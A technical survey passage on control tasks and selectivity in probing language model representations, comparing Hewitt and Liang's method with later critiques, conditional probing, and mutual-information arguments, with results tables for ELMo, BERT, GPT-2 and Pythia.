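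The bilinear probe became more selective because its real-task accuracy rose by 2.0 points while its control accuracy rose by 0.7, not because it memorized less. Some of this improvement may be chance, because the two sets of results for the default bilinear probe differ by 0.7 points in real-task accuracy.

Hewitt and Liang did not adjust weight decay for batch size, so a value of 0.1 may give a stronger or weaker penalty in another program. They also note that the values that worked would have been hard to guess. Finding a selective MLP therefore requires a search, whereas linear and bilinear probes are relatively selective without one.

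Hewitt and Liang tested early stopping by ending training after a fixed number of steps. The default maximum of 100,000 steps is about 40 passes through the training text, so the shortest run, with 1,500 steps, covers only about 60% of the text. Early stopping still had little effect on selectivity in tagging. Common words probably occur often enough in part of a single pass for a probe to learn their labels, and those words count most toward control accuracy. Early stopping did make the MLPs more selective on dependency edges.

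### Conflicting settings in the 2019 paper

The paper gives conflicting sizes for the hand-picked probes. The caption of the results table gives all the tagging probes a rank or hidden size of 10, but the main text gives 10 for the linear probe and 45 for the MLPs. For the MLPs, 10 is more likely to be right, because the introduction, another passage in the results and *Designing and Interpreting Probes* all mention hidden layers of 10 units.

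For MLP-2 on dependency edges, the caption gives a hidden size of 50, while the main text gives a weight decay of 0.1. The rest of the paper mentions both as useful settings, so it does not settle which is correct. The probe's 3.0 points of selectivity are therefore not clear evidence for either limit.

Other errors are less important. Hewitt and Liang write that they tried six methods but describe and plot only five. They give R one column for each word in the vocabulary, although it needs one for each of the 1,024 numbers in a vector. They also describe the matrix for dependency edges as having a single row, which cannot be true of the bilinear probe.

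Hewitt and Liang published their code, data and experiments in a worksheet on CodaLab, a platform for reproducible research. The worksheet is a better source than the paper for the settings needed to reproduce the MLP results exactly.

### Limits that favor word identity

A tightly limited probe can still rely on word identity. Pimentel and colleagues showed this by training linear probes under many different limits on several kinds of representation. These included BERT, a language model that reads each word in context; fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence; and what they call one-hot representations, which contain only the word's identity.

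Pimentel and colleagues trained probes on Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish to predict either parts of speech or the grammatical relation between two connected words, such as subject or object. For each combination of language, representation and task, they trained 50 probes with a limited rank and 50 with a penalty on the nuclear norm.

The nuclear norm of a matrix W is the sum of its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in each of its independent directions. The rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. Training with the penalty minimizes

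−Σ log p(t | h) + λ‖W‖∗,

where p(t | h) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label t for a vector h, and ‖W‖∗ is the nuclear norm. Larger values of λ push more of the singular values toward zero. Pimentel and colleagues varied λ from about 0.001 to 8 and also trained probes without the penalty.

One-hot representations gave the highest accuracy in all five languages when the limit on the nuclear norm was tightest. Pimentel and colleagues explain that the word's identity is the most important clue in these tasks and that a very simple probe probably cannot use much else. They consider it nonsensical to conclude that one-hot vectors encode more grammar than BERT, and they argue against choosing probes for simplicity alone.

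Their method may have given the one-hot representations an extra advantage. They kept all the other representations fixed, but trained the one-hot vectors together with the probe. The nuclear norm penalty applies only to W, so it does not measure what the probe stores in the word vectors. If training makes every word vector ten times as large, W can be a tenth as large and produce the same scores. This cuts the nuclear norm to a tenth, although the probe and vectors together have memorized just as much.

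To compare representations over the whole range of limits, Pimentel and colleagues calculate the Pareto hypervolume. It is the area under a curve that shows the best accuracy reached at each level of complexity, so a higher value means better accuracy across the range. For part-of-speech tagging, the values are:

| Language | Limit | BERT | fastText | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | Nuclear norm | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
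| | Rank | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| English | Nuclear norm | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| | Rank | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Finnish | Nuclear norm | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| | Rank | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Marathi | Nuclear norm | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| | Rank | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Turkish | Nuclear norm | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| | Rank | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

BERT does better than the one-hot representations in every language under both limits, so the one-hot representations have an advantage only with the simplest probes. In Basque and Finnish, fastText has a higher value than BERT when the limit is on the nuclear norm, but a lower value when the limit is on the rank.

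These results are compatible with the low control accuracy of small probes on ELMo. An ELMo vector mixes a word's identity with information about its context, so a probe needs some capacity to pick out thousands of individual words. A one-hot vector encodes the identity directly. Limiting the probe therefore makes memorization difficult only if words are hard to recognize from the representation.

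### Later tests and current practice

*Probing for Understanding of English Verb Classes and Alternations* (2022) repeats three of the 2019 tests on a task about English verbs, limiting the probe's size, training data and weights. The default linear probe had a selectivity of 42.0 points, higher than either default MLP. Limiting its size to 20 or 100 dimensions lowered selectivity, while a limit of 300 raised it slightly to 42.9. The best MLP in the same test reached 41.4. Accuracy on the real task stayed between 98.3% and 99.1%.

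The small sizes had the opposite effect on the linear tagger of ELMo, whose selectivity rose by seven points at rank 10. The number of labels may be one reason. A linear probe's rank cannot exceed the number of labels, so a size of 20 would not restrict which functions the probe can represent in a task with fewer than 20 labels. Any change in selectivity would then have to come from how the factored matrix trains.

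Work on newer models often uses smaller probes than the 1,000-unit MLPs of 2019. The MLPs in *Model Internal Sleuthing* have only 64 hidden units but still memorized more than linear probes on most of the English models, so a small hidden layer is not enough to make an MLP as selective as a linear probe. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) varies the size of its probes on Qwen2.5 models and also trains probes with random labels or random vectors as controls.

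Penalties on large weights are also common. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an L2 penalty of 10 for some of its linear probes. It uses a weight decay of 0.001 for a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and trains that probe for 200 passes without early stopping. The two numbers are not comparable because they belong to different training methods. The effect of a penalty also depends on the scale of the vectors. If every number in the vectors is doubled, a linear probe can produce the same scores with weights half as large, which cuts the L2 penalty to a quarter. The study avoids this problem for the probes with the L2 penalty by first rescaling each input to have a variance of one.

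Another approach is to compress the vectors before they reach the probe. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a control that multiplies each vector by a fixed random matrix R, reducing it to 64 numbers. The probe then works like a linear probe of limited rank, except that R is not trained. In the 2019 experiments, training could adapt the corresponding matrix to the labels, including random ones. With R fixed, a linear probe can learn only 64 weights per score.

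However, random compression usually keeps distant words far apart, so it preserves much of the information about which word a vector came from. The entries of the matrix have a variance of 1/64, so the squared distance between two vectors stays the same on average, with a standard deviation of √(2/64), or about 18%, of its original value.

The same study also trains probes on shuffled labels, but shuffling labels across individual examples only gives the chance level and does not measure how much compression limits memorization.

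## What selectivity shows about layers and models

A researcher can use the same probe on different layers or models to find out which represents a property best. Selectivity is harder to interpret in these comparisons than in comparisons of different probes on the same representation, because control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe.

### Two layers of ELMo and an untrained network

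Peters and colleagues, and several later groups, found that probes tag parts of speech slightly better from ELMo1 than from ELMo2. Hewitt and Liang questioned whether this means the lower layer represents parts of speech better. They trained the same probes, with default settings, on ELMo1, ELMo2 and Proj0, the LSTM with random weights that reads ELMo's bottom-layer word vectors. ELMo learned these word vectors, so they may already separate many nouns from verbs.

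These are the results for part-of-speech tagging, with control accuracy calculated as real accuracy minus selectivity:

| Probe | Representation | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Proj0 | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| | ELMo1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| | ELMo2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| MLP-1 | Proj0 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| | ELMo1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| | ELMo2 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

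Both probes are slightly less accurate on ELMo2 than on ELMo1, but clearly more selective. The change in selectivity between two representations is

change in real accuracy − change in control accuracy.

For the linear probe, this is −0.6 − (−6.0) = 5.4 points. The whole gain comes from lower control accuracy.

The error-reduction ratio compares the errors on the two tasks. Unlike selectivity, it shows no advantage for ELMo2 with the linear probe, where it is 0.90 on both layers. With MLP-1, the ratio does favor ELMo2, by 0.75 to 0.63.

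The results for dependency edges are less consistent:

| Probe | Representation | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | Proj0 | 79.9 | 84.2 | −4.3 |
| | ELMo1 | 89.7 | 83.0 | 6.7 |
| | ELMo2 | 84.5 | 78.3 | 6.2 |
| MLP-1 | Proj0 | 86.5 | 95.5 | −9.0 |
| | ELMo1 | 92.5 | 93.5 | −1.0 |
| | ELMo2 | 89.5 | 88.1 | 1.4 |

Hewitt and Liang write that probes on ELMo2 are strikingly more selective than those on ELMo1, for all probes and both tasks. The bilinear probe is an exception, with a selectivity of 6.2 on ELMo2 and 6.7 on ELMo1. This half-point difference could be due to chance, so the probe is about equally selective on both layers. From ELMo1 to ELMo2, its control accuracy falls by 4.7 points and its real accuracy falls by 5.2.

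### Whether word identity explains ELMo1's higher accuracy

Hewitt and Liang use the tagging results to suggest another explanation for ELMo1's higher accuracy. Their argument has four steps:

1. Knowing which word a vector came from helps a probe tag it, especially in combination with other clues.
2. The same probe gets more control labels right on ELMo1 than on ELMo2, so words are easier to recognize from ELMo1. This makes sense because ELMo1 is closer to the word vectors at the bottom of the network.
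3. A probe on ELMo1 can therefore make more use of word identity when it predicts real tags.
4. ELMo1's higher accuracy may come from this, and not from a better representation of parts of speech.

The probe's accuracies are consistent with this explanation. Per 10,000 tokens, the linear probe gets 600 more control labels right on ELMo1 than on ELMo2, but only 60 more real tags. Easier access to word identity would account for the whole difference in tagging accuracy if it let the probe correct 60 of its 340 tagging errors on ELMo2.

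However, the control task shows only that the probe could have used word identity more on ELMo1, not that it did so or that this produced the 60 extra tags. ELMo1 could make words easier to recognize and also represent parts of speech better. Recognizable words are also not enough for high accuracy. Words are easiest to recognize from Proj0, yet the linear probe's accuracy on the real part-of-speech task is lowest there. On dependency edges, Proj0 again has the highest control accuracy but is far behind both ELMo layers on the real task.

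Higher selectivity also does not show that ELMo2 is the better representation. Suppose someone adds random noise to every ELMo1 vector, lowering the linear probe's real accuracy from 97.2% to 96.6% and its control accuracy from 71.2% to 65.2%. Selectivity rises from 26.0 to 31.4 points, matching ELMo2's, although the noise has only destroyed information. Control accuracy could well fall further than real accuracy, because the probe must distinguish individual words for the control task but mostly just classes of words for the real task.

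Probes tag parts of speech about equally well from ELMo2 and Proj0. The linear probe is 0.3 points more accurate on ELMo2, and MLP-1 is 0.1 points less accurate. Accuracy alone therefore does not show that ELMo2 has learned anything about parts of speech that a random network does not already provide. But words are much harder to recognize from ELMo2, and Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on it must make up for this by using properties that emerged when ELMo was trained. Selectivity is more informative here than for ELMo1 and ELMo2, because there is almost no difference in real accuracy for word identity to explain. The argument still assumes that the probe on Proj0 uses the word identity available to it.

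Pimentel and colleagues interpret the same comparison differently. They argue that researchers need a more complex probe to avoid misinterpreting what a model has learned, because ELMo2 and the untrained baseline tie under MLP-1. They add that the linear probe's result shows only that the information is perhaps more accessible in ELMo, not that the baseline lacks it.

Their point about accessibility is right, but a more complex probe would probably not separate the two representations. MLP-1 is already more complex than the linear probe, and switching to it removed ELMo2's small advantage. A perfect probe could not rank the layers if each layer preserves the whole sentence. The question of which layer represents parts of speech better therefore has to be about how easily a probe can use the information. Pimentel and colleagues agree that ease of extraction matters but do not offer a way to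 measure it.

### Giving every probe the word

Two years later, *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) re-examined ELMo's layers with a different method. If one layer has an unfair advantage because words are easier to recognize from it, the advantage can be removed by giving the probe the word itself whichever layer is being tested.

The usual way to control for word identity is to train one probe on the layer's vector and another on the bottom-layer word vector, then subtract the second score from the first. This can hide useful information. For example, a representation might indicate only whether an ambiguous word such as "saw" is a noun or a verb in its sentence, and contain nothing about unambiguous words. Because most words are unambiguous, a probe on this representation would score lower than a probe on the word vectors. The difference would be negative even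 though the representation contains information that the word vectors lack.

In conditional probing, both probes therefore receive the word vector B. The score for a layer's vector h is

Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0]),

where [B; h] is the two vectors joined end to end, and 0 is a vector of zeros that keeps the input the same length. Perf is the average log-probability that the probe gives to the correct label, in bits. A probe that gives the correct label a probability of one half scores −1. An improvement of 0.20 bits means that the probability of the correct label is typically about 15% higher, since 2 to the power of 0.20 is about 1.15.

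Hewitt and colleagues trained linear probes in both ways on ELMo's two contextual layers:

| Property | Subtraction: ELMo1 | Subtraction: ELMo2 | Conditional: ELMo1 | Conditional: ELMo2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, detailed tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Type of dependency | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
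| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Giving the probe the word vector cuts ELMo1's lead over ELMo2 in part-of-speech tagging from 0.04 bits to 0.02 for the 17 tags, and to 0.01 for the detailed tags. Much of the lead therefore came from information already in the word vectors, as the 2019 argument suggested. But ELMo1 remains slightly ahead, so ELMo2's high selectivity was not a sign that it represents parts of speech better. For types of dependency, such as subject or object, ELMo1 keeps most of its lead.

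Simple subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers of RoBERTa, a language model with 12 contextual layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word vectors fades, while the rest lasts much deeper into the network.

Conditional probing compares layers more directly than selectivity does because it measures the information a layer adds beyond the word's identity. The result still depends on the kind of probe. A linear probe can add up evidence from the word's embedding and the layer's vector, but it cannot learn to use a feature of the context differently for each word.

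### A control task on an untrained GPT-2

The abstract of the 2019 paper describes control tasks as ones that only the probe can learn. This suggests that control accuracy measures only the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this assumption in *Probing via Prompting* after a control task produced a puzzling result.

They compared three ways of reading parts of speech from GPT-2, a 12-layer language model:

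- **Logistic regression:** a linear probe on the vectors of the last layer.
- **MLP:** a two-layer probe with 512 hidden units, on a weighted average of all the layers. Training also sets the weights of the average.
- **Prompting:** GPT-2 reads the sentence followed by the word in question, then predicts a symbol for the tag as its next token. GPT-2 itself stays frozen. Training adjusts only a prefix, a series of 200 artificial tokens placed before the input.

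To see how much each method could learn by itself, Li and colleagues also applied it to a copy of GPT-2 with every parameter reset to a random value. On this copy, prompting got 13.14% of the real tags right, barely more than the 12.58% from always choosing the most common tag. The two probes did much better, so prompting seemed to learn the least on its own. But by the control task, prompting seemed to learn the most, since it had the highest control accuracy and the lowest selectivity on the trained model.

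Li and colleagues reasoned that if control accuracy came only from the probe, a method should do equally well on the control task whatever representation it reads. They therefore ran the control task on the random model too:

| Model | Method | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained GPT-2 | Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| | MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| | Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
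| Random GPT-2 | Prompting | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| | MLP | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| | Logistic regression | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |
| Most common label | | 12.58 | 6.58 | |

Control accuracy fell by 66.8 points for prompting, 23.9 for the MLP and 13.0 for logistic regression. Li and colleagues concluded that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe.

The large fall for prompting is the least surprising, because a prefix works by steering GPT-2's own computation and can do little when that computation is random. The results for the two ordinary probes are better evidence about the vectors, because each probe had the same settings for both models and still memorized far fewer labels from the random model.

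The ranking of the methods also changes between the two models, with prompting memorizing the most on the trained model and the least on the random one. Control accuracy can therefore rank methods by their capacity to memorize only for a given representation.

Selectivity is misleading on the random model. Prompting has the highest selectivity of the three there, but it is barely more accurate than always choosing the most common label. That strategy would have a selectivity of 12.58 − 6.58 = 6.00 points, because the most common real tag covers more tokens than the most common control label. Prompting's 5.48 points reflect this difference in label frequencies.

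### Capacity and readable words

If a model gave every word the same vector, no probe, however large, could beat guessing on the control task. At the other extreme, one-hot vectors let even a linear probe store a separate label for each word. Real representations fall in between, and the harder it is to tell words apart, the more capacity a probe needs to memorize the same labels.

In the 2019 tagging results, control accuracy depends on both the probe and the representation. Replacing the linear probe with MLP-1 raises control accuracy by 20 to 23 points on each of the three representations. Replacing Proj0 with ELMo2 lowers it by 10.5 points for the linear probe and 7.3 for MLP-1. Hewitt and Liang rely on this second effect when they compare layers, treating lower control accuracy on ELMo2 as evidence that words are harder to recognize from that layer.

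Training a model can change control accuracy in either direction. Probes recognize words more easily from the untrained Proj0 than from the trained ELMo layers, but less easily from the random GPT-2 than from the trained one. One likely reason is that Proj0 keeps ELMo's learned word vectors and adds a single random LSTM, while the random GPT-2 is entirely untrained, including its word vectors. The probes on GPT-2 also trained for only one pass through the data, which may be too short to memorize words from random vectors. Researchers who use an untrained network as a baseline therefore need to say which parts they left untrained.

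### Layer and model comparisons in later work

Researchers still use selectivity to compare layers and models. Aduah and Meyer trained an MLP with 50 hidden units on every layer of seven models, for six African languages. In tagging, selectivity was low in the early layers, rose through the middle, peaked in the deeper layers and fell slightly at the end. They take this to confirm that middle-to-late layers encode syntax more effectively.

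Falling control accuracy could produce part of this rise. Words tend to become harder to recognize in deeper layers, as *Model Internal Sleuthing* found for dictionary forms, and this raises selectivity even if real accuracy stays the same. Plotting real and control accuracy separately for each layer would show whether deeper layers make tags easier to predict, in which case real accuracy rises, or just make words harder to recognize, in which case only control accuracy falls.

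The same caution applies to comparisons between models. AfroLM, trained from scratch on 23 African languages, had the highest selectivity in four of the six languages, and Aduah and Meyer conclude that it encodes a lot of part-of-speech information. Because they represent each word by its first piece, a model that splits words into shorter pieces could have lower control accuracy and therefore higher selectivity. Higher real accuracy would support their conclusion more directly.

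In some studies, ranking layers by selectivity instead of the real score changes which layers are best. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, probed ten language models for 58 properties of words, such as how common, concrete or pleasant they are. For each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict people's ratings or other measurements from the words' vectors. For the control probe, they shuffled the values among the words. They scored both probes by R² on words left out of training.

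Each word appears only once in this dataset, so the control has the same weakness as other random labels drawn for each example. With accuracy as the score, it would only subtract chance from every layer's result. R² behaves differently because it penalizes confident wrong predictions. When predictions ŷ have the same average as the held-out values y but are otherwise unrelated to them, the expected squared error is the sum of their variances, and

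control R² ≈ 1 − (Var(y) + Var(ŷ)) / Var(y) = −Var(ŷ) / Var(y).

Fitting random values in the training set makes a probe's predictions vary, and the more they vary, the lower its control R². Control R² in the study ranged from −0.58 to −0.01, so subtracting it always made selectivity higher than the real score.

Selectivity can therefore favor a layer because a probe overfits more on it. Suppose one layer has a real score of 0.60 and a control score of −0.05, while another has 0.55 and −0.20. The probe predicts the real values less well from the second layer, but that layer's selectivity is 0.75, compared with 0.65 for the first.

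The choice between real R² and selectivity matters for the study's five encoder models, which read text in both directions. Counting one best layer for each case, the last fifth of the layers contained 29.66% of the best layers by real R² but only 7.41% by selectivity. A late layer with the highest real R² can miss having the highest selectivity only if another layer has a lower control score. For the five decoder models, which read from left to right, the figures were 0.52% by real R² and 0.86% by selectivity. Tikhomirova and Wulff's conclusion that late layers are rarely best is therefore secure for decoders, but for encoders it depends heavily on the measure.

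### Selectivity during training

Wang and colleagues compared representations at different stages of training in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, using 19 checkpoints from the first training step to step 143,000. At each checkpoint, they trained linear probes on every layer for 12 tasks. Five tasks concern statistics of single tokens, pairs and triples, four concern syntax, and three concern meaning, such as whether a name refers to a person or a place. The syntax and meaning tasks have ordinary word-type controls, and their training and test texts share words.

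For many tasks, including part-of-speech tagging, selectivity followed the real score almost exactly during training because control scores changed very little compared with real scores. If the control score stays the same, selectivity is the real score minus a constant, so the two curves have the same shape. In these cases, selectivity adds little to what the real score shows about the course of learning.

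The choice between selectivity and real scores also had little effect on the measured timing of learning. Wang and colleagues find when a property's readability rises fastest on a logarithmic scale of training steps. They compare this point with the first peak in Concept Energy, which measures how strongly the model's training loss responds to the directions a probe uses. Using real scores instead of selectivity changed which came first in only one of the 12 tasks for each model.

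Stable control scores are somewhat surprising after the results for GPT-2, since a Pythia model is still almost random after one training step. The difference may come from how the probes were trained, though neither study tests this. Wang and colleagues trained their classification probes for ten passes through the data, while the GPT-2 probes were trained for one, and longer training gives a probe more time to memorize words from random vectors.

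Control scores can also change during training. *Model Internal Sleuthing* tracks OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B through training. Accuracy in predicting a word's dictionary form tended to fall as training went on, while selectivity gradually rose, so control accuracy must have fallen even faster. Dictionary forms were becoming harder to read, although selectivity alone would suggest they were becoming easier.

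Two of the syntax tasks had negative selectivity at every checkpoint in both Pythia models. One is to predict the direction and distance from a word to its parent in the dependency tree, and the other is to predict the number of steps from the word to the root. Recognizing the word is of limited help in either task because the answer depends on the sentence. "Dog" may be next to its parent in one sentence and six words away in another. The control task only requires recognizing the word, which a linear probe can easily do from Pythia's vectors, so the control task is easier than the real one. Part-of-speech tagging avoids this problem because most words nearly always have the same tag.

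Selectivity still rose during training in these two tasks. For example, if control accuracy stays at 70% while real accuracy rises from 45% to 60%, selectivity rises from −25 to −10 points. The negative values show that the tasks depend heavily on context, and the upward trend shows that the answers became easier to read from the models. Wang and colleagues still advise caution in comparing the timing of Concept Energy with a selectivity curve that is negative throughout.

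For the five tasks on token statistics, by contrast, selectivity was above the real score throughout training. Their training and test sets have no types in common, so control R² is negative, as it is for the shuffled word ratings. For example, a real R² of 0.80 and a control R² of −0.15 give a selectivity of 0.95. The extra 0.15 comes from the control probe's overfitting and is not evidence of how well the model represents the statistic.

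## Whether selectivity should decide which probe to use

Hewitt and Liang propose that a good probe should score high on the real task and low on the control task. They give no formula for weighing the two scores and picked their recommended settings by hand. Their proposal amounts to preferring the probe with the highest selectivity among those with similar real accuracy. If the real accuracies are equal, that is the probe with the lowest control accuracy.

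The condition on real accuracy matters because selectivity alone can favor a poor probe. In the GPT-2 experiment by Li, Cotterell and Sachan, logistic regression was more selective than the MLP (40.8 points versus 24.4), but its accuracy on the real tags was about 4.5 percentage points lower.

Hewitt and Liang do not define how close two accuracies must be to count as similar. This hardly matters for tagging from ELMo1, because all the probes in their main results score between 97.0% and 97.5%. Under the rule, the best choice is the linear probe of rank 10, which has the highest selectivity. On dependency edges, accuracy on the real task ranges from 89.0% to 94.7%, so it is unclear which probe is best under the rule.

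Pimentel and colleagues agree that probing needs controls but reject this rule. They recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex it is.

### Fixed labels and ambiguous words

One objection is that a control task removes the ambiguity of words such as "love", so a lookup table can solve it almost perfectly.

The best reply is that a control task measures only the ability to recognize words and recall their labels, so it does not need to resemble language. If the control label of "love" changed with the context, a probe would also have to read the context, and a low score could mean that it failed to do that or failed to recall the label. Recalling one label per word is also most of what memorization can contribute to real tagging, since each word's most frequent tag is right for about 92% of tokens.

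The objection does expose a gap, however, because fixed labels do not measure a probe's ability to memorize combinations of words, such as the fact that "saw" is a noun after "the". Zhang and Bowman suspected that their probes memorized such combinations with untrained encoders. Two probes with the same control accuracy could differ in this ability, so choosing the more selective one does not guard against this kind of memorization.

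### Whether to penalize memorization

Pimentel and colleagues also ask why memorization should count against a probe at all. Knowing a language involves memorizing as well as generalizing, as in learning words. They consider it artificial to prefer probes that are bad at memorizing.

But a speaker's memory of words is part of what the speaker knows. A probe's memory of its training labels comes from the annotators, so it is not evidence about the language model. Selectivity also does not penalize facts that the language model has memorized. French nouns, for example, have a grammatical gender that learners often have to memorize word by word. Suppose a model has learned these genders from text and its vectors for feminine nouns share a feature. A small linear probe can then read the gender of nouns that were not in its training data, and its selectivity will be high. If the vectors have no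 such feature, the probe must memorize each noun's gender from the labels, much as it does in the control task, and its selectivity will be low.

The objection is stronger for properties such as dictionary forms, where almost every word has a different answer. Low selectivity then results from the task, so it is not a reason to reject the probe.

### Probing as an estimate of mutual information

The most general objection comes from information theory. Let T be the tag of a token and R its vector. The entropy H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before anyone sees the vector, measured in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the mutual information,

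I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

Pimentel and colleagues argue that this is what probing should estimate. Nobody knows the true probabilities p of the tags given the vector, but a probe supplies estimates q. Its average loss on new text, the cross-entropy, is

H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q).

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so

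I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

In English, Pimentel and colleagues estimate the tag entropy H(T) at 3.61 bits, and their best probe on multilingual BERT has a cross-entropy loss of 0.23 bits. The vectors therefore hold at least 3.38 bits of information about the tag. A weaker probe with a loss of 0.30 bits would give a bound of 3.31 bits, which is also true but less informative. The best probe is thus the one with the lowest loss, whatever its size. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 MLPs for each estimate and kept the one with the lowest loss on validation data.

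On this view, a probe that learns the task well has found the information in the vectors. Pimentel and colleagues therefore call it a false dichotomy to ask whether the representation encodes linguistic structure or the probe has learned the task.

The argument is valid, but mutual information cannot distinguish one model from another. If no two tokens in different contexts share a vector, the vectors determine the sentence, so they contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does. The same holds for every layer that preserves the sentence, even in an untrained network. With perfect probes, the result would depend on English and not on BERT. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) compares this to an intercepted message in code, which has high mutual information with the enemy's plan even if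 breaking the code would take an impossible amount of computation.

Pimentel and colleagues draw the same conclusion about perfect probes. They acknowledge that Hewitt and Liang may have been asking how easily a probe can extract the information, but they leave defining ease of extraction to future work.

Their experiments show why a definition is needed. They compare BERT with fastText, whose vectors depend only on the word, and call the difference in information the gain. They estimate it by subtracting the loss of the best probe on BERT from the loss of the best probe on fastText:

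| Language | H(T) | Loss on BERT | Loss on fastText | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |

The true gain cannot be negative, because a BERT vector determines the word and therefore its fastText vector, but the estimated gain was positive in only five of 11 languages. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to how hard it is to learn the necessary functions from limited data. So even the most accurate probes partly measured how easy the tags were to learn.

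Later in 2020, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues took a different position in *Pareto Probing*. They write that purely optimizing a probe's performance reveals nothing about the representation, only about the sentence. The distinction is now common. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates the questions of whether information is present, whether a linear probe can decode it, and how complex a probe must be to extract it. Selectivity cannot be used to determine whether information is present, but the mutual-information argument does not rule out using it for the other two questions.

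### Whether selectivity and gain are equivalent

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, use the same mathematics to defend Hewitt and Liang. They rearrange the formula for a probe's loss:

H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q).

"An Information Theoretic View on Selecting Linguistic Probes" argues that a probe's loss can be low either because the vectors have high mutual information with the labels or because the probe's predictions have a low divergence from the true label distribution. It interprets the second case as the probe learning the task, and concludes that the dichotomy is valid. But the divergence cannot fall below zero, so a probe can never do better than the information in the vectors allows. A low divergence means that the probe has found that information, which is close to what Pimentel and colleagues had argued.

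Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that selectivity and gain are nearly the same criterion. To compare them, they measure selectivity by cross-entropy, as the loss on the control task minus the loss on the real task. If C is the control label, the difference is

H(C) − H(T) − I(C; R) + I(T; R) + KL_C − KL_T,

where KL_C and KL_T are the divergences of the control probe and the real-task probe. They assume that the control labels are independent of the vectors, so that I(C; R) is zero. What remains is I(T; R), a constant and the difference between the two divergences. The estimated gain has a similar form. It equals the true gain plus KL_W − KL_T, where KL_W is the divergence of the probe on word vectors. Zhu and Rudzicz treat the differences between divergences as measurement errors and conclude that the two criteria have very similar errors.

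The assumption of independence does not hold for control tasks based on word types. The control label depends entirely on the word, so a vector that reveals the word also determines the label, and I(C; R) equals H(C). The expression then becomes

KL_C − KL_T − H(T | R).

For a given representation, H(T | R) is the same for every probe. Selectivity therefore ranks probes by KL_C − KL_T, and a probe ranks higher if it is worse at fitting the random labels. Hewitt and Liang designed selectivity to measure this property. The corresponding term in the gain, KL_W, measures how poorly a probe learns real tags from word vectors. A probe could be bad at one of these tasks and good at the other.

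To test the agreement, Zhu and Rudzicz trained MLPs with more than 10,000 combinations of settings on multilingual BERT. They ranked the probes by selectivity, measured in accuracy, and by gain, measured in cross-entropy, then calculated Spearman correlations. A value of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. For comparison, they also correlated accuracy with cross-entropy within each method:

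| Language | Selectivity and gain | Accuracy and cross-entropy, random labels | Accuracy and cross-entropy, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| French | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Spanish | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

The correlations between selectivity and gain are weak. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.09 to 0.16 would mean that selectivity and gain put two randomly chosen probes in the same order about 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Zhu and Rudzicz describe these correlations as high because they match those in the other two columns, which they call very strong baselines, but the baseline correlations are weak too.

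The low values in the other columns suggest that switching from accuracy to cross-entropy alone can greatly change the ranking. So the experiment does not show that selectivity and gain disagree, either. A better test would measure both in cross-entropy, as in the derivation, but Zhu and Rudzicz do not report that correlation.

The two criteria led to more similar general advice. By both, stopping before 24,000 training steps could make probes worse, and a small weight decay helped. Probes with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units also did better by both criteria than even simpler probes, so choosing a probe for its selectivity does not always lead to a linear one. Belinkov cites the study as showing that the criteria are almost equivalent in theory and in practice, but these results do not support so strong a claim.

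### Keeping the whole trade-off

A researcher can also avoid choosing a single probe by reporting every probe that no other beats on both accuracy and simplicity, as Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues recommend. The idea also works with control accuracy as the measure of complexity. Of the tagging probes in Hewitt and Liang's main results, five remain:

| Probe | Real | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% |
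| Linear, dropout 0.4 | 97.1% | 67.3% |
| Linear, no limit | 97.2% | 71.2% |
| MLP-1, no limit | 97.3% | 92.8% |
| MLP-1, dropout 0.4 | 97.5% | 93.4% |

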